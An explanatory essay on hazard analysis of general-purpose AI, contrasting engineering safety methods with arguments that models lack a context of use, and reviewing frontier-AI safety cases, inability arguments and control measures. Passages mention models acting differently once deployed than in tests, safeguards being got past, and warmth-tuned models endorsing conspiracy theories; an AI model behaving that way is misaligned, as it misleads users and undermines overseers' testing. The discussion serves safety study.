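# Hazard analysis of general-purpose AI and the missing context of use

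## What hazard analysis is and why it starts from a defined use

In engineering, hazard analysis is a methodical search, done in advance, for the ways a system could hurt someone. Makers of aircraft, nuclear plants, weapons and industrial robots use it to list the dangerous conditions a system could get into, work out what would cause each one, and choose safeguards. Regulators and customers rely on that work when they decide whether to let the system operate.

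The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf and Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety at Delft University of Technology, argue that nobody can properly do a hazard analysis of a general-purpose AI model. An analyst needs to know what a system is for, and a general-purpose model isn't for anything in particular. Such a model, like the ones behind today's chatbots, can serve many tasks that its developer never listed. The strength of this argument depends on what analysts do with facts about use and when they need them.

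The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the severity of that event with its probability. For example, an icy bridge is a hazard, and the risk depends on how many people drive over it and how fast.

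Failure and harm can occur separately. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international software vocabulary that defines failure as the loss of a system's ability to do a required job, or to do it within specified limits. A lift that stops at a floor and won't move has failed, usually without hurting anyone. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a method that looks for hazards in the interactions between people, software and organisations, gives an example of harm without failure, in which an aircraft flies into the ground while fully under control. Analysts who search only for technical faults can miss such cases.

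Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements. A car that has never crashed may have avoided crashes by luck, so assurance requires reasons that an outsider can check.

### The steps of an analysis

The Department of Defense sets out eight elements of the process. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also lists eight steps. The two lists differ, but their core steps come in much the same order.

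The analyst first draws a boundary around the system. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over. For a nuclear power plant, a release of radioactive material falls inside the boundary, while the wind and the nearby city fall outside. The engineers can't control the wind, but they still have to know about the city because a release can kill people who live there.

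Analysts next state how the system will be used. The Department of Defense standard includes this in its definition of a "system", an arrangement of equipment, software, people and other elements that performs "a designated function within a stated environment". Under the standard, analysts looking for hazards must consider the intended use, the operating environment, the points where people interact with the machine, and the users' bodies, knowledge and skills.

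Analysts then list the hazards. In the *STPA Handbook*, stakeholders first name the losses they consider unacceptable, such as deaths or the loss of an aircraft. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to one of those losses in some worst-case environment. For example, "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight" is a hazard, but "Aircraft in flight" isn't, even though it could also end in a crash, because flying is what aircraft are for. So an analyst needs to know a system's purpose to tell its hazards from its normal operation. The analyst also needs to know the system's surroundings to identify the worst case. For a nuclear plant, the worst wind is the one that blows towards the city, and its direction depends on where the plant is.

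Each hazard then gets a severity and a probability. In the Department of Defense scheme a catastrophic mishap could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost $10 million or more. A negligible one might cause an injury that costs nobody a day's work. Probabilities run from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. The analyst reads the risk level off a grid:

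| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill is rated at least "medium" unless engineers eliminate it. The severity and probability ratings both depend on use. Severity depends on who and what is nearby. Probability depends on how often people run the item and how many copies they run, so the standard describes each probability level twice, once for a single item and once for a fleet. A "remote" event is unlikely in the life of one item, but one can reasonably expect to see it across the fleet.

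Someone must then decide how much risk is tolerable. In the US military, a designated authority has to accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. If the risk is serious or high, a representative of the users must formally agree first, which requires knowing who the users are. Engineers elsewhere often set the target as a safety integrity level, a band of permitted failure rates for a protective function. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the band for level 4, the strictest, as one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. A demand is an occasion when the protective function has to act. For example, a machine must stop when a worker's hand crosses a light barrier, and how often that happens depends on the factory.

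Engineers derive safety requirements from the hazards and the target. They first try to eliminate the hazard through design. If they can't, they reduce it by changing the design, then by adding protective devices, then warnings, and finally signs and training. Khlaaf gives two example requirements for an automated car. The system requirement is that the car shall get into the correct lane for an upcoming turn. The safety requirement is that it shall not cross a lane boundary if that would cause any other road user moving at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 m/s².

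That limit is a change of about 7 km/h each second, which is mild braking. A car that cuts across two lanes in front of a van to catch its exit meets the first requirement but breaks the second. Khlaaf argues that safety engineers worry about the harm a system does while meeting its specification, as well as the harm it does when it fails to. The safety requirement also depends on the context of use, because it is written for roads with lanes, speed limits and other traffic. The engineers would have to write a different one for a driverless truck in an open-pit mine with no marked lanes.

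The last step is to check the system. The National Academies distinguish verification, or checking that the engineers built the system to its specification, from validation, or checking that it is the right system for its purpose. For the lane rule, testers might run the car through merges at various gaps and measure how hard the vehicles behind have to brake. They would choose merges like the ones the car will meet. Khlaaf describes assessors rating each risk again once the safeguards are in place, and repeating the process until no unacceptable risk is left.

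According to *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), a paper on MIT's system-safety site, engineers usually can't predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but a thorough hazard analysis can still prevent whole classes of accident. For example, a valve that vents excess pressure works even if no one predicted why the pressure would rise. Analysts can therefore work from a fairly coarse description of use, as long as it covers what the system does, where, and who is nearby.

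### Operational design domains

Automated driving led engineers to write that description down formally, as an operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines it, following the driving-automation standard SAE J3016, as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These include weather, geography, time of day and road features. Khlaaf, who later extends the idea to AI in general, takes it from *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), a report for the US road-safety agency.

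Real ODDs can be narrow. Standardland's *ODD* entry gives two examples. One is a feature that drives only on well-kept, access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather. The other is a vehicle that drives only inside a mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

Khlaaf observes that a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather is not necessarily safe on city roads or in bad weather. The steps above explain why. Analysts working on a freeway-only car have little reason to list a child stepping out between parked cars, so nobody rates that hazard, writes a requirement for it or tests it. Even a million freeway miles without an incident would not show whether the car can avoid the child. The National Academies also warn that a machine learning system will perform worse in conditions that its training data cover poorly. A vision system trained on clear pictures of stop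 signs will have trouble with the same signs in harsh weather.

Under guidance from the University of York, the car must also detect when it has left its domain and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a driver. But the National Academies point out that the detector may itself rely on machine-learned vision, in which case the car will sometimes be wrong about whether it is inside its domain. If developers can't show that the car is safe within the domain they chose, they may have to narrow it.

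A car has a defined use even at level 5, the highest level of automation. ISO's *Road Vehicles* specification gives such a car an unlimited operational design domain (ODD) because it can operate everywhere, but "everywhere" covers only places and conditions. The task is still driving, and an analyst still knows roughly how heavy the car is, how fast it goes and what it might hit.

Regulators now use the same method. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. The draft rules emphasised defining an ODD and required manufacturers to show that they had found and reduced the hazards for the system's intended scope, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

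### Random and systematic failures

Older methods of hazard analysis were developed for hardware, whose parts fail at random, as when radiation upsets a circuit or a relay sticks. Engineers can measure how often this happens and work with an average time between failures. Software doesn't wear out. Khlaaf gives the example of two threads that wrongly access the same variable at the same moment. That failure is systematic, meaning that it has a definite cause in the design and can return whenever the timing recurs, until someone changes it.

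The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows that a system can fail without a broken part. The landing software treated sensor noise as a sign of touchdown and shut down the descent engines while the craft was still above the surface. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, classifies this as a design error.

An analyst needs to know more about use when failures are systematic, because a systematic failure happens as often as the circumstances that trigger it, and those depend on the use. A failure rate measured in one setting may therefore be a very poor estimate of the rate in another. Adler and Klaes note that safety standards apply their numerical targets only to random hardware faults and treat every software fault as systematic. For software, engineers instead use more rigorous development methods when a failure could do more harm. Those methods give less assurance with machine learning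 because, as Khlaaf puts it, a model's design determines only how it learns, not what it will learn.

Three tools come up repeatedly in the dispute over AI. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each component of a system could fail and what would follow. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method described in the handbook above, analysts name the losses to prevent, model the whole system as a set of feedback loops, find the control actions that would be unsafe, and work out why they might occur. In a safety case, developers set out step by step why they believe a system is safe enough for a stated context, and give evidence for each step.

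### Safety as a property of the whole system

STPA rests on the principle that safety is a property of a whole system in its environment, not of any component alone. Nancy Leveson, who co-developed STPA, has defended this principle for decades and contrasts safety with reliability. An engineer can test a valve on a bench and say how reliably it meets its specification, but asking whether the valve is safe is meaningless without knowing what plant it is in. Similarly, a gun fired in an empty desert may be both reliable and safe, while the same gun fired in a crowded mall is just as reliable but no longer safe. Leveson concedes in a footnote that environmental conditions such as heat or magnetic interference can affect reliability too, but holds that a component's safety is "undefined except in a specific environment".

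Leveson and Thomas describe brake pedals that kept breaking in a flight simulator but not in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software didn't reproduce this dip, so pilots pressed the pedals harder and for longer. The best repair was to the software, and nobody would have found that by studying only the pedal.

Dobbe has applied this principle to AI. The principle has a limit, though, because knowledge of a thing's nature can justify alarm without context much more easily than it can justify reassurance. The Department of Defense's military standard, for example, defines a hazardous material as one that could cause harm because of its chemical, physical, toxicological or biological nature, and the definition doesn't mention use. Engineers evidently do call some things dangerous before they know where those things will go. But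 they can't use that knowledge alone to call anything safe, say how likely the harm is, or choose between a locked cabinet and a blast wall.

### Model, product and deployment

Safety claims depend on surroundings, so it matters who makes them. Adler and Klaes distinguish three kinds of claim. The supplier of a component claims that the component has certain safety properties. The manufacturer of a machine claims that the machine is acceptably safe for its intended use. The company that runs the machine claims that it is acceptably safe as the company actually uses it.

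The claims connect through assumptions. For example, the supplier of a component that detects workers with an infrared camera has to assume that a worker's body heat shows through whatever the worker is wearing. The manufacturer can't make that true by engineering, so the assumption may become a restriction on the intended use, such as a clothing rule that the factory then has to enforce.

AI systems divide in a similar way into models, products and deployments. A model is the trained network, which turns inputs into outputs. A product is what a company builds on a model by adding an interface, instructions, filters and a purpose, such as drafting clinical notes. A deployment is that product in use in a particular place, such as one hospital with its own nurses, with or without permission to write to the patient record. The hospital can find out nearly everything the analyst needed in the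 steps above. The product's maker knows the purpose and can specify the kind of user, but the model's developer may not know that the hospital exists.

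## The argument that a general-purpose model has no context to analyse

A developer who doesn't know that a hospital exists can't analyse what a model might do there. Khlaaf and Dobbe each build an argument on this gap. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A condition is a hazard, with a severity and a likelihood, only relative to some use of a system in some setting.
2. A general-purpose model has no specified use or setting.
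3. So an analyst can't list the model's hazards or rate their risks.
4. People decide how much risk to tolerate for a particular application, so nobody can set a tolerable level for the model by itself.
5. An assurance claim states, with evidence, that a system's risks are within the tolerable level.
6. So nobody can properly make an assurance claim about a general-purpose model.

Most of this is ordinary safety engineering. Only the claim that the model has no specified use is about AI in particular.

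Researchers have published long lists of harms from language models, but Khlaaf argues that these lists don't show how a harm arises in a particular system, what follows from it, how probable it is, or how to look for it. "Gives false information", for instance, could mean giving the wrong release date for a film or the wrong dose of a drug.

Khlaaf published this diagnosis in March 2023, soon after chatbots reached a wide public, and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in June 2026. Khlaaf argues that most algorithm audits check general properties and ignore the conditions of operation. General-purpose models lack an operational design domain, which Khlaaf says has made evaluating them "intractable due to the sheer number of applications".

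Khlaaf compares the problem with type certification in aviation, where a regulator approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. No standard assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle across all domains. Khlaaf therefore thinks it is unproductive to assume that someone must first work out how to evaluate a general-purpose model for every conceivable task.

The comparison shows only that a regulator can certify a design without knowing about every deployment. A type certificate covers an aircraft design that airlines fly on many routes, with different crews and cargoes. But the regulator still knows that the design is for an aircraft, so it knows that stalls and engine fires matter. The developer of a general-purpose model knows less about how it will be used, because the same model drafts a wedding speech for one person and advises another on drug doses.

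### Why a more reliable model isn't enough

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) argues that a model that makes fewer mistakes at every task is not necessarily safer in every use. The chapter applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, and the first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

One of its examples is software that predicts crime. Engineers can adjust such a model until its outputs pass a test for bias. But police officers may still use their discretion to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, and data from those arrests may then be used to train the next version. An analyst who examined only the model would miss this loop, so Dobbe would extend the analysis to where the data come from and how officers use the predictions.

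*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) adds two shorter cases. Accurate facial recognition lets a malicious owner persecute a group more reliably, so reliability isn't sufficient for safety. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flights can be safe even with an unreliable forecast because crews get real-time measurements and train for sudden changes.

The argument doesn't depend on models being bad at their tasks. Reliability still helps (pilots prefer good forecasts), but a much more capable model would face the same objection.

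Dobbe wrote the 2025 paper in response to the first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by 96 experts. The report defined an AI system's safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Dobbe objects that this treats safety as a matter of the model's outputs, although the definition also mentions nefarious uses and high-stakes settings, which are facts about the surroundings.

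### The curse of flexibility

Leveson calls a problem peculiar to software the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but software has no such physical limit, so developers keep adding functions until no one can understand the design. Dobbe quotes Leveson as saying that nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the previous twenty years could be traced to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The worst cases are those in which no one clearly understands what the program should do or what it must avoid.

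Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case. The developers can't explain much of what happens inside a large model, and they expect other companies to build products on it. The people who make the model are therefore far from the people who know what a particular hospital or power grid needs. In the 2022 chapter, Dobbe had already called large language models "unsafe by design" because they are very flexible and lack workable safety requirements.

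The 2025 paper concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Dobbe argues that "we cannot make any claims on safety" without a context, and that engineers can state safety goals only for a whole system and must then derive the model's requirements from those goals.

Dobbe also asks whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe and answers "In some ways, yes". This is in tension with the argument because it looks like a claim about safety made without a context. Hazardous materials suggest a way to resolve the tension, since their nature alone can justify caution but not reassurance. Similarly, a model that is very flexible and poorly understood warrants caution anywhere, but those properties don't show how dangerous it is in a particular setting.

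Dobbe's practical advice is milder than the word "oxymoron" suggests. Dobbe argues that building a simpler model may make more sense for many safety-critical settings, and that people who do use a general-purpose model should analyse the whole system to determine what limits the model needs. The conclusion is best read as a claim that nobody can certify the model by itself, which leaves open whether a particular use of it is safe.

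### Too many uses, or an incomplete question

Khlaaf and Dobbe make different claims, because "intractable" does not mean the same thing as "we cannot make any claims". Finding the driving time from Paris to every other address in France is a huge task, but every address has an answer, and a faster computer would help. The question "How long does it take to drive from Paris?" is ill-posed, meaning that it has no answer until someone names a destination, and a faster computer would not help.

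Khlaaf's claim is true only if a model's uses are too numerous to assess one by one and too varied to sort into a manageable number of groups. If marketing emails and job applications pose the same hazards and need the same safeguards, one analysis can cover both. Khlaaf argues that even a risk common to several domains can have different sources and consequences in each. That is plausible for medicine and law, but Khlaaf doesn't estimate how many distinct analyses a model would need. The paper's own scheme sorts applications into 17 sample domains, though each covers many uses.

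Dobbe's claim assumes that a model in isolation can't be called safe or unsafe, which Leveson's principle supports. It also assumes that the developer knows too little about how the model will be used to give even a coarse description. This second assumption is more debatable, because the maker of a chatbot knows that members of the public type questions and read the answers. But a hazard analyst needs to know what the system does, where it is used, and who is nearby, and knowing that it answers typed questions reveals very little about the last two.

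Dobbe's argument also assumes that "any use at all" is not a context, which is too strong if taken literally. The statement "This model is safe in every possible use" is complete, though almost certainly false, and "This model could cause a catastrophe in at least one use" is also complete and could be true. But people usually ask whether the model is safe enough without having a use in mind, and that question has no answer.

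Purely as an informal illustration, Khlaaf rates the hazard that a language model produces biased text as "critical" in severity and "occasional" in likelihood, between one in 1,000 and one in ten, without naming an application. If the problem is just the number of uses, this rating could be a rough starting point to refine for each use, but if the question is ill-posed, the rating means nothing until someone specifies the use, such as ranking job applicants or writing song lyrics.

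The newest edition of the survey that Dobbe criticised, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), mostly describes the problem as one of too many uses to analyse. It defines "open-ended domains" as environments with a very large set of possible scenarios, where developers typically can't anticipate and test every use. According to the report, the diversity of uses makes it "very difficult" to design tests that anticipate every failure. Developers and regulators also struggle to keep track of the applications, because companies in many sectors build on the same few models.

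But the same edition, which lists Dobbe as an informal reviewer, defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe "in a particular context", which is closer to Dobbe's position. It defines a hazard more loosely than engineers do, as any event or activity that could cause harm. An analyst could list such hazards without knowing how the system would be used, but couldn't say how likely or severe they were.

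Bengio and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. This is good evidence that general scores can hide harm, but weaker evidence that safety is undefined without a context, since a better benchmark might have caught the change.

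Two other recent papers describe this difficulty in practice. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), conventional risk management requires assessors to list the full scope of an activity before approving it. Assessors won't authorise an AI agent, which carries out tasks with little supervision, if they can't describe what it will do. Many agents with a broad remit therefore never get past the experimental stage. Organisations usually respond by restricting the agent's actions until it fits a traditional assessment, which also rules out many of the tasks people wanted it for.

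*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, treats the question of how accurate a general-purpose model is as close to ill-posed. One can calculate a narrow AI's accuracy against a task fixed in advance, but the open-ended outputs of a general-purpose model have no settled standard of correctness. For example, a number-plate reader gets a plate right or wrong, whereas a summary of a witness statement might contain no errors and still leave out a detail that a detective needed.

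Khlaaf and Dobbe are probably both right, but about different questions. "Is this model safe enough?" is incomplete because it doesn't specify a use. Asking whether the model is safe enough in each of its uses completes the question but makes it far too large. If the number of uses is the only problem, analysts can start with the most common and most dangerous ones and make real progress on the whole. More testing of the model alone won't answer the incomplete question, but naming a use makes it answerable at once.

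### Obstacles that remain once the use is known

Naming a use for a general-purpose model makes hazard analysis possible, but the analysis can still be difficult. Khlaaf describes two obstacles that engineers meet when they apply established safety methods to machine learning, and both remain after a use is named.

Engineers can't yet measure failure rates for machine-learning models and compare them with a target, as they can for control equipment. The models are large, their behaviour is partly random, and they fail in new ways that nobody has learned to quantify. That makes it hard even to decide what level of risk is tolerable for a given hazard. Khlaaf treats estimating likelihoods as an open problem that needs new methods from fields ranging from machine learning to social science.

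Counting errors gives only limited evidence of safety. Suppose a hospital wants to show that a note-writing tool makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one note in 10,000. By a standard statistical rule, it would need about 30,000 consecutive notes without such a mistake to be 95% confident. Even then, the result would hold only if later notes resembled the sample. A new clinic or a new kind of patient could expose a systematic fault that the sample never triggered.

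The other obstacle is that the usual ways of checking software don't transfer to learned models. Engineers can examine ordinary code without running it, prove mathematically that it meets its specification, or test it comprehensively. Khlaaf writes that equivalent techniques for machine learning are unfinished or don't exist. Even finished ones would be limited because a model's design doesn't determine what it will learn. The usual methods are still worth using on the conventional software around a model. Khlaaf cites a case in which a coding error produced a value that wasn't a number, which led to uncontrolled acceleration.

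Both obstacles also affect narrow systems, such as a camera that only recognises stop signs, so answering the argument about missing context would not remove them. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that computer scientists still can't give the robust, quantified assurances that mature safety-critical industries often require.

### Military use and the question of who sets the limit

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the policy research group AI Now Institute, apply the argument to defence in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They accuse AI companies and AI-safety organisations of "safety revisionism", or keeping the terms of safety engineering while changing their meaning. For example, a red team in cybersecurity stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond, but "red-teaming" in AI has come to mean probing a model for harmful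 outputs, often with no particular use in mind.

Khlaaf and Myers West fear that officials will take the familiar words as a sign that a system meets military standards. They use the aircraft comparison again to argue that a commander can learn little from a model's puzzle scores about how well it will select targets. They repeat the word "intractable", but they also write that AI safety "cannot be effectively evaluated in the abstract", which is closer to Dobbe's position.

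Khlaaf and Myers West's most distinctive addition concerns tolerable risk. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in routine living. He held that in a democracy technologists should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that society has made no such decision about AI, so the companies have in effect made it themselves.

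Some people propose average human performance as the limit instead. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this because AI systems fail differently from people and less predictably. An AI translator and a human translator might make the same number of mistakes, but a supervisor who knows which passages confuse people wouldn't know where to check the machine's work.

The lack of a decision about how much harm to accept is a separate problem from the lack of context. Starr could propose a number because the technology was specific, so a defined use is probably necessary for setting a limit, but it isn't sufficient. A legislature could know exactly how an army uses a model and still never say how many wrongful deaths it would accept.

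The paper gives two examples from the US military. The Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima to create a framework for evaluating general-purpose models in defence. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the task force assessed broad capabilities and ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer, by contrast, described commercial models as "not recommended for operational use cases".

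The other example is Israel's use of general-purpose models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which then helped to identify targets. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that such models were known to perform poorly in Arabic and that translation errors can pass into the other systems used for targeting.

These cases support the complaint that general scores are a poor substitute for hazard analysis, but they don't show that analysis was impossible. Translating intercepted calls to help choose targets is a specific use, and an analyst who knew of it could have listed the hazard that a mistranslated word leads to a strike on the wrong house.

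### When the user hides the context

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion by thinking about misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they hold that, with a few exceptions, we must specify a context "before we can even meaningfully ask an AI safety question".

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention only a project deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the fraudster never shows to the model. A model would have to refuse every request for an email to avoid ever writing a phishing email.

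The missing context here differs from the one in Khlaaf's argument, where the analyst doesn't know how people will use the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's analyst may know that fraudsters will use it for phishing, but the model can't identify which requests come from them. An analyst can ask a hospital how it uses a model, and the hospital has good reason to answer, but a fraudster has good reason to lie. A better description of intended use therefore does little to prevent misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defences elsewhere, for example in email scanners.

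They make the same point about disinformation. In research they cite, true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones did. A model that never stated a falsehood could therefore still help a propagandist, who would ask it for accurate summaries and add the misleading framing afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of biological weapons has held up less well. They argued that the relevant information was already online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. But Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. This weakens the suggestion that models add little, but not the point that many of a would-be attacker's questions would look like ordinary biology.

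Narayanan and Kapoor name AI-generated child sexual abuse material as an exception, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. The premise that every hazard depends on a use is therefore too broad, though it holds for most of the hazards in this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor also say their reasoning applies less strongly to accidents and bias than to misuse.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that safeguards sometimes belong in the model and sometimes in the product or deployment around it. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, since they say that training models to refuse harmful requests isn't useless. But the reply is about where to put safeguards, while Khlaaf and Dobbe ask what anyone can claim about safety once they are in place. A developer can make a model safer without knowing how it will be used, but can't promise that it will be safe in a particular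 use.

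## The reply that a model can be assessed by the harms it could cause in any use

One reply to Khlaaf and Dobbe is that a developer who can't promise that a model will be safe in a particular use may still be able to show that it can't cause a particular disaster in any use. Analysts specify the losses in advance, as in the first step of STPA, and leave the uses open. A fire inspector can similarly rule out a tank of water catching fire without knowing where the tank stands, although the water could still flood a basement.

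*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes what such an assessment could look like for frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose ones. A safety case has to state an operational context, which Buhl and colleagues take to mean roughly the setting in which people use the model, above all who has access and how. On that reading, use by anyone with an account for any purpose is a context, and they expect such widespread deployment to be the usual one.

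This context is broader than a level 5 car's, because the car's task is always driving. A chatbot's task is also open, so the reply works only if analysts can say something useful without knowing the task.

### A sketch of a safety case for open-ended use

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a hypothetical model that took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Anyone with a free online account can send it requests, and a second AI flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. People keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, through better prompts, added software tools or further training. The case therefore holds only while improvements stay within a margin set by the developer, such as a year of expected gains from prompts and tools. Once they exceed it, the developer must write a new one.

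Under the objective, the risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million (10⁻⁷) or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

To show that the system meets this objective, the developer argues that the model is safe enough because it can't cause such harm, even if it tries. The developer breaks this "inability argument" into "red lines", each a specific dangerous capability, and offers evidence that the model crosses none of them. The evidence includes expert opinion on where the lines belong, test results, a report from outside red-teamers and a forecast of how much the model could improve after release. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

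### Why an inability claim needs no list of uses

Suppose that every way of causing some disaster with a model's help requires the model to perform one difficult step. If the model can't perform that step, nobody can cause the disaster with its help, whatever product they use or reason they give. That one finding, if true, covers every use, including those nobody has thought of, so the analyst doesn't need to know whether the model will be used in a hospital or to write a wedding speech. The question of whether any use of the model could help cause the disaster is also complete, because it specifies the harm and covers all uses.

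The hard part is showing that the finding is true. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines inability as being incapable of causing a catastrophe "in any realistic setting", even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. To establish this, according to the paper, a developer would need a red team to work out how users, or the model itself, could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the model. The red team would then design proxy tasks such that a model that fails them couldn't carry out the real strategies.

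The model must fail these tasks even after engineers train it to do them, and the engineers need good reason to think that this training would have brought out any hidden ability. The model must also remain unable to do them for as long as it is in service. The red team must be about as good at finding strategies as the people who might later misuse the model.

Clymer and colleagues say that this last condition could be difficult to justify, since a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy or find the best software to wrap around the model. The analyst has in effect replaced a list of uses with a list of routes to disaster, which is probably much shorter because most uses of a chatbot could not lead to 1,000 deaths. But missing a route undermines the conclusion, just as missing a hazard undermines an ordinary analysis.

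### What a limit of one in ten million would take to demonstrate

A developer couldn't show that the risk is below 10⁻⁷ a year by waiting to see what happens. If disasters occur at random at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the developer needs enough uneventful years to bring that chance down to 5%:

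e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁷ = 3 × 10⁷ years

That is 30 million years of operation without a disaster. Running many copies at once doesn't solve the problem, because the limit applies to the whole deployment. A year in which a million copies run still counts as one year. Even if the limit applied to each copy separately, the copies would share the same systematic faults. A newly discovered way past the safeguards could work on all of them in the same week.

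Clymer and colleagues give the example of a much looser limit, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the whole period of deployment. By the same reasoning, demonstrating that even this limit is met would take about 3,000 deployments without a catastrophe.

The claim must therefore rest on argument and proxy tests. Nuclear engineers also quote accident rates too low to observe, but they can estimate them partly from the measured failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable rates for the faults of a large model, so a figure of 10⁻⁷ would mostly reflect the developer's judgement. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use broad qualitative objectives, or stand-ins such as capability thresholds, and to move towards direct measures of risk as methods improve.

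### Harms that the objective leaves out

A model could meet the objective and still cause many deaths. Suppose a chatbot's mistakes about drug doses caused 500 deaths a year, each in a separate incident. None of these incidents would kill 1,000 people, so none would count against the objective. A biased ranking of job applicants would not count against it either.

Buhl and colleagues deliberately limit their paper to catastrophic risks. They acknowledge in a footnote that a safety case may also need arguments about failures in high-risk settings and the diffuse effects of widespread use. An inability argument suits harms that take skill to cause, but many accidents result from a lack of skill. Such an argument would do little to show that the chatbot's patients are safe, because they die when the model does its job badly.

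Buhl and colleagues concede that, even for catastrophes, open-ended use makes it "virtually impossible to assess all possible risk scenarios individually". They suggest that developers may have to narrow the scope, for example by writing safety cases for specific applications, although better methods might let them keep the scope broad. Narrowing it would give Khlaaf and Dobbe much of what they ask for.

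### Once the model has the capability

An inability argument fails as soon as the model can do the dangerous thing. Buhl and colleagues expect this to happen if capabilities keep growing, and think inability is unlikely to be the main argument in the long run. Clymer and colleagues describe three arguments a developer could make instead: that control measures prevent the harm, that the model reliably behaves well although it could do damage, and that trustworthy AI advisers judge the model safe.

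A control argument depends directly on facts about deployment, such as who has access and what the monitors catch. An argument from good behaviour also depends on these facts, though less directly, because it assumes that the model will behave once deployed as it did in tests. Users may collectively try much harder than the testers did to make it misbehave.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already relies on safeguards to address harm from chemical and biological weapons. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for extra protection. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.

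In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it falls short of CB-2. For CB-1, the company therefore relies on protections, including automated filters, access controls and security against theft of the model. With these in place, it considers the catastrophic risk low but not negligible. Anthropic reaches the same conclusions on both thresholds in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the November models didn't reach CB-2 either.

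The CB-2 verdict is a current example of an inability argument, and the evidence for it is mixed. Biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped, and no expert has rated any model as equal to a world-leading specialist. The testers found that the model offered few original ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. But in a defensive exercise, teams used the model to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease, and graders couldn't reliably tell the general biologists' plans from the specialists'. Anthropic accepts that the general biologists largely overcame their lack of expertise in that scenario.

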